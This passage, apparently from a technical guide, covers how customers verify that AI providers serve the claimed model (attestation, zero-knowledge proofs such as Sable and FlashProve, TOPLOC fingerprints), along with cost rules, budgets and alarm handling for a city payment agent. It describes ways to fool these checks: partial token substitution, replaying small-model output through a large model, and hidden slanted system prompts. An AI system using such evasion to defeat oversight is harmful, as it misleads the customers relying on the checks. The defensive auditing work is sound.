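Customers who rely on attestation have to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that they depend on the maker's secret keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The provider also has to use serving software that outsiders can inspect, since they can learn little from a hash of a secret program. Attestation can't find bugs in the approved software either. One of Claude's faults in 2025 came from the compiler for Anthropic's own code, and a server running the approved version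 of that code could have passed attestation while giving wrong answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that a model with those weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

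Proofs take a lot of computation because they must account for every intermediate value in the model, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

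Newer systems can handle much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which could let customers check that a routing service hasn't secretly swapped the model. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, and the system doesn't check random sampling or reveal that a reply was cut short.

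Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the rule for when to stop. Proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. That is practical for an occasional audit but not for every call an agent makes. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and enough of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits only open-weight models.

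These systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one that providers normally serve. They replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in the original can vary between runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Sable's version and the original favoured the same next token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics tests. A customer therefore needs a measure of closeness to the original model as well as a valid proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which reduces the work of proving by covering only randomly chosen layers, treats this closeness as a property that providers should report separately.

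Song proposes proving random samples of the calculation that the server actually performed, with an allowance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's demonstration on a small model (0.6 billion parameters) took about 450 seconds. Partial substitution is therefore still a problem, although the customer knows how much the proof allows.

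### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses far fewer resources. It relies on *locality-sensitive hashing*, which gives similar codes to similar data, because an ordinary hash would change completely after a tiny rounding difference. After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. A checker with the same weights runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model, then compares the values with the provider's.

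The checker allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in order of magnitude, and it also limits smaller differences. Across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches. Swapping in another model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden system prompt produced at least 67. One of those prompts told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. The method made no errors in these tests. For a 13-billion-parameter model, recording the values took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds.

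The provider has to add the recording step to its software, and the checker needs the weights and the full prompt, so customers of closed models can't use the method. It is also less reliable for subtle changes. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions was small, and the researchers didn't test compression of the KV cache. A provider can also defeat the method by having a small model write the reply, then running that reply through the large model to produce the right values. Token-DiFR handles this case better because it checks whether the large model would have chosen those tokens.

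### A correct model with a slanted prompt

A provider can prove that it ran the approved model and still return a biased answer, for example by adding an instruction to recommend a sponsor's printers. Attestation of the program and weights doesn't cover instructions that arrive with each request. TOPLOC can detect an added instruction only because the checker knows what the prompt should have been.

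Song's design requires the provider to commit to its hidden system prompt along with the weights, so the provider can't quietly switch prompts for some customers. But the prompt stays secret, so a prompt that favoured the sponsor from the start would pass every check. The proof also doesn't show whether the search results or database records in the model's input are true. To find favouritism in the printer recommendations, the auditor still has to swap the brand names and compare the answers.

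## Choosing checks by cost and acting on an alarm

Running all these checks on every call would cost more than most agents are worth. An auditor with a fixed budget has to pick the checks that prevent the most harm per dollar and keep some money and staff time to handle alarms.

### When a check pays

A check on a call pays when

p × c × L > price + delay + A × h.

On the left, p is the chance that the result is faulty, c is the chance that the check catches the fault, and L is the loss avoided by catching it. The right side consists of the price of any extra calls, the cost of waiting, and the cost of alarms. A is the share of calls that raise a true or false alarm, and h is the cost of handling each alarm.

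Suppose 1% of lookups are faulty, and a wrong lookup costs the city $300 when it decides a payment. Asking two other providers costs 5 cents, catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 3% of healthy results. The harness sends all the requests at once, so the delay is negligible. About 3.9% of calls raise an alarm, and each alarm takes six minutes of an employee's time, which costs $5. The check therefore costs about 24 cents per call and prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × $300 = $2.70. For a lookup where an error costs only $1, it prevents an average loss of less than a cent. The check breaks even when an error costs about $27. Since 19 of the 24 cents pay for the employee's time, reducing false alarms would help more than making the calls cheaper.

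Delay can matter as much as price. In tests by Dip and colleagues, faulted runs took 18.9 seconds with their harness and 9.2 seconds without checks. The extra time costs about 13 cents if an employee paid $50 an hour is waiting for the answer, and nothing if the agent is working overnight. The harness itself made no extra model calls, but token use still nearly tripled, partly because the agent took more turns.

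*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a similar rule from a mathematical model, without field data. This rule also accounts for the agent's own mistakes, which a check on its inputs can't prevent. If the agent spoils 10% of its tasks even when its inputs are correct, the check is worth 10% less. A more expensive check is worthwhile only if the extra faults it catches justify its extra cost. Raising the catch rate on payment lookups from 90% to 95% is worth only 15 cents per call.

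### Spending a fixed budget

1. Turn on the checks that cost almost nothing per call, such as rejecting undocumented parameters and reading any notice that comes with a reply. Save every request and reply.
2. Sort the agent's calls by how much an error would cost, with irreversible actions at the top.
3. For each group, list the checks that can detect the likely faults, and start with the one that saves the most per dollar.
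4. Before adding another check, recalculate its value using only the faults that the first one misses.
5. Stop when the next check would cost more than it saves, and keep a reserve for the fuller tests that alarms will trigger.

The auditor won't know the fault rate at first, but can estimate it by checking a random sample of real calls. If 300 reliable checks find no faults, the rate is probably below 1%.

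Figures marked "est." in the table are rough estimates, and any that depend on the price per call use 2.5 cents. The unmarked figures come from the studies described above.

| Method | Access needed | Extra calls | Money | Delay | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Published parameter list | None | Almost none (est.) | Almost none (est.) | Misnamed filters | Bad values under valid names |
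| Count rule | Counts and "not" filters | 2.3 per faulty result, 5.2 per healthy one | 6 to 13 cents per result (est.) | About 10 seconds per faulted run | Ignored filters, capped counts | Errors that keep the sums consistent |
| Learned rules | Recorded healthy replies | None | Almost none (est.) | Almost none (est.) | Impossible values, wrong formats | Plausible values, truncation |
| Known-answer tests | Confirmed answers | 18 if 16% of replies are bad, 373 if 0.8% are (est.) | $0.45 to $9 (est.) | Hours to a week (est.) | Wrong values, weaker answers | Rare faults, tests the provider recognizes |
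| Model Equality Testing | Trusted copy | 250 | Under $1 per audit | Under an hour (est.) | Swapped models, most 4-bit copies | Many 8-bit copies, occasional swaps |
| Token-DiFR | Model weights, known sampling method | None if it replays saved replies | $1 to $2 for new replies, plus the trusted copy (est.) | Minutes (est.) | Quantization, faulty token selection | Faults in closed models |
| One-word fingerprints | Official endpoint | 240 | A few cents at most | Minutes (est.) | A different model | Possibly quantized copies |
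| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 an hour | $0.14 a year | About a day | Changes to the model | Rare faults, faults present from the start |
| Border inputs | Text replies at temperature zero | 15 an hour | $2.20 a year | An hour or more (est.) | Changes to the model | Rare faults, faults present from the start |
| Several providers | Separate suppliers | 1 or 2 per call | Double or triple the price (est.) | Wait for the slowest reply | One provider's faults | Shared errors |
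| Paired requests | Control over one feature | 200 (est.) | $5 (est.) | Minutes to weeks (est.) | Favouritism, throttling | Faults that affect both versions |
| Attestation | Provider's cooperation | None | 3 to 15% less output | First token up to 16% later | Swapped model or program | Slanted prompts, bugs in approved software |
| Proof with Sable | Provider's cooperation, open weights | None | 6.4 cents per long request | 92.5 seconds | Swapped model, altered reply | Slanted prompts, false input data |
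| A person reading the output | The agent's output | None | Half an hour a week | Days (est.) | About 70% of quiet failures in one assistant | Believable wrong numbers |

### A budget for 10,000 calls a day

Suppose the city's payment agent makes 10,000 lookups a day, and 1% of them, or 100, trigger payments. Each lookup costs 2.5 cents, the price used for a web search in *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on checking AI-written misinformation. With the same fault rate, losses and detection rates as before, scattered faults cost $399 a day, including $300 from one wrong payment.

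The table compares four plans. The spot check sends 200 randomly chosen lookups to one other provider. For simplicity, it has the same detection rates as asking two. The monitor sends one known-answer request an hour.

| Plan | Extra calls a day | Price of calls | Reviewing alarms | Loss avoided | Net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple every call | 20,000 | $500 | $1,935 | $359 | −$2,076 |
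| Triple the payment calls | 200 | $5 | $19 | $270 | +$246 |
| Spot-check 2% | 200 | $5 | $39 | $7 | −$37 |
| Hourly monitor | 24 | $0.60 | Almost none | Almost none | −$0.60 |

Tripling every call would lose money even if the calls were free, because employees would have to review 387 alarms a day.

The table covers only scattered faults, which makes the spot check and the monitor look useless. If an update made every lookup wrong, losses would run at about $1,660 an hour. The monitor would raise an alarm within an hour if its request exposed the fault, and the harness could then send 400 known-answer requests, for $10, to measure how much of the traffic was affected. Even if tripling already protected the payments, cutting the fault from a day to an hour would save about $9,500 on the other lookups. The monitor costs $219 a year, so it would pay for itself even if this happened only once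 in 40 years.

The spot check is worth its $5 if the auditor counts its alarms instead of reviewing each one. On a normal day, about 8 of the 200 lookups raise an alarm. If the fault rate rises to 10%, about 23 will, which is hard to miss. A rise from 1% to 2% adds only about two alarms a day and would take weeks to confirm.

The best plan is therefore to triple the payment calls, run the monitor and count the spot-check alarms, for about $30 a day. If a wrong payment were easy to reverse and cost only $20 instead of $300, tripling the payment calls would lose money too.

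### DailyBench and the cost of carrying on

Someone has to keep paying for a monitor while nothing is wrong. DailyBench stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, at 25 cents per test, though the total was only about $200. In the payment example, $5 a day is well worth spending because it helps prevent $270 in losses. The same sum is harder to justify for a public benchmark, which has no payments of its own to protect.

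Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly border-input checks at 52 cents per endpoint per year, based on actual prices for inexpensive endpoints. DailyBench's $1,825 a year would pay for these checks on about 3,500 such endpoints.

A newer daily benchmark, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It puts about 100 everyday questions to 16 models, and a full run costs about $50. To save money, the researchers test some expensive models weekly and the two most expensive, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only every two weeks. A week-long fault in either of those two could begin and end between tests. Scores also moved enough from day to day to change the models' rankings. The researchers suggest that models may improve and degrade after release, but chance could explain much of the movement, since random sampling alone can shift a score on 100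 questions by a few points.

An alarm from a cheap monitor can trigger a more expensive test, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log probability tracking this way. At the rate of alarms in their field study, running a $50 test after each one would cost about $43 a year per endpoint, compared with $18,250 for running it daily. The Moonshot AI verifier's settings check and five-minute image test can also save money by exposing a broken endpoint before anyone spends 15 hours on the full suite.

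Monitoring is worth doing only if an alarm would change what the auditor does. Anand and Singh show that knowing a tool's condition has no value when the same check is best whether the tool is healthy or degraded. If the auditor would triple the payment calls anyway, the monitor adds little for those calls.

### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose the harness uses the judge model from the SilentGuard study, which flagged 82.4% of faulty results and 13.9% of healthy ones. If 1% of the 10,000 lookups are faulty, it flags 82 of the 100 faulty results and 1,376 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only about 6% of these 1,458 alarms are true, and reviewing them all at six minutes each would take 146 hours a day.

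Each alarm still carries information, because it raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 6%. In terms of odds,

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of faulty results flagged / share of healthy results flagged).

The odds that a result is faulty start at 1 to 99, and a flag from the judge multiplies them by about 6. A flag from a second check multiplies them again if that check's mistakes are independent of the judge's. Comparing the flagged results with those from two other providers catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 3% of healthy results, so a flag from this check multiplies the odds by 30. That leaves 74 true alarms and 41 false ones, so 64% are true. Reviewing them takes about 11.5 hours, and the extra calls cost $73. Requiring both checks to agree also misses eight more faults.

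The second check has to work differently from the first, because having the same judge review the same evidence again would mostly repeat its mistakes.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested combined checks on citations, some of which were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone caught 91.6% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the good ones. When a rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to the model, the two together caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. If 1% of citations were bad, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from about 5% to 21%. The researchers treat the combined results as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

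How the checks are combined also matters. In an earlier run, the model could call the same program whenever it chose. It again caught 99.0% of bad citations but wrongly flagged 43.1% of good ones. Models with such tools tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup found no match. An auditor who raises an alarm whenever any check fails will likewise raise many false alarms.

### What to do after an alarm

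The harness should first repeat the check, but not any action, because this clears up many short faults. On ToolMaze tasks where the fault lasted for two calls, Dip and colleagues found that repeating only flagged calls raised success from 32.5% to 46.4%. Repeating every call raised it to 56.0%, but that can also repeat a payment. Some payment services accept a unique reference number that prevents a repeated request from paying twice. The harness should keep a result in the log even if it passes the second time, because the fault may be intermittent.

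If the result fails again, the harness should withhold it, since many agents use a suspect value despite a warning. Withholding does harm when having no answer is worse than having a doubtful one, or when the next program treats a missing amount as zero. On the faults it was designed for, automatic repair did better than withholding unless a wrong answer did about 44 times as much harm as a correct one did good. On new faults, withholding did better once a wrong answer did more than 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one did good. The auditor seldom knows before a repair which kind of fault has occurred, so repaired payment amounts still need independent confirmation.

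The next option is to switch providers, which can make things worse if the alarm is false. Suppose the usual model misreads 2% of clauses when healthy and 20% when faulty, while a weaker fallback always misreads 8%. If 6% of alarms are true, staying with the usual model gives an average error rate of about 3%, so switching more than doubles the errors. If 64% are true, staying gives about 14%, so switching is better. The two options break even when one alarm in three is true. Switching also fails if the fallback shares the fault, for instance because both providers use the same host, so the auditor should test the fallback before it is needed.

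If the action is irreversible or the providers still disagree, a person should decide. The reviewer needs the original request, both replies and the check that failed, because a warning alone gives them nothing to judge. Sending reviewers too many alarms does harm, because someone who sees 16 false alarms for every true one will probably start approving payments without looking. Waiting for a person can also make an urgent payment late.

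The auditor should then collect the evidence: the exact request, the raw reply, the time, the account, the model name and settings, and the results of the extra queries. The auditor can do this only if the harness was already saving them. Stored contracts can leak, so the city should limit access to the evidence and set a date to delete it.

Finally, the auditor should report the problem to the provider with a few reproducible examples, which are more useful than a general complaint and don't require guessing at a motive. The auditor shouldn't send the whole test set, because the provider could then recognize the questions. Reports can also help other customers when the fault is in shared software. Moonshot AI works with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix such faults in the software itself, and plans to publish vendors' results. When the provider reports a fix, the auditor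 should repeat the failed test and add some unused questions before sending it payment lookups again.
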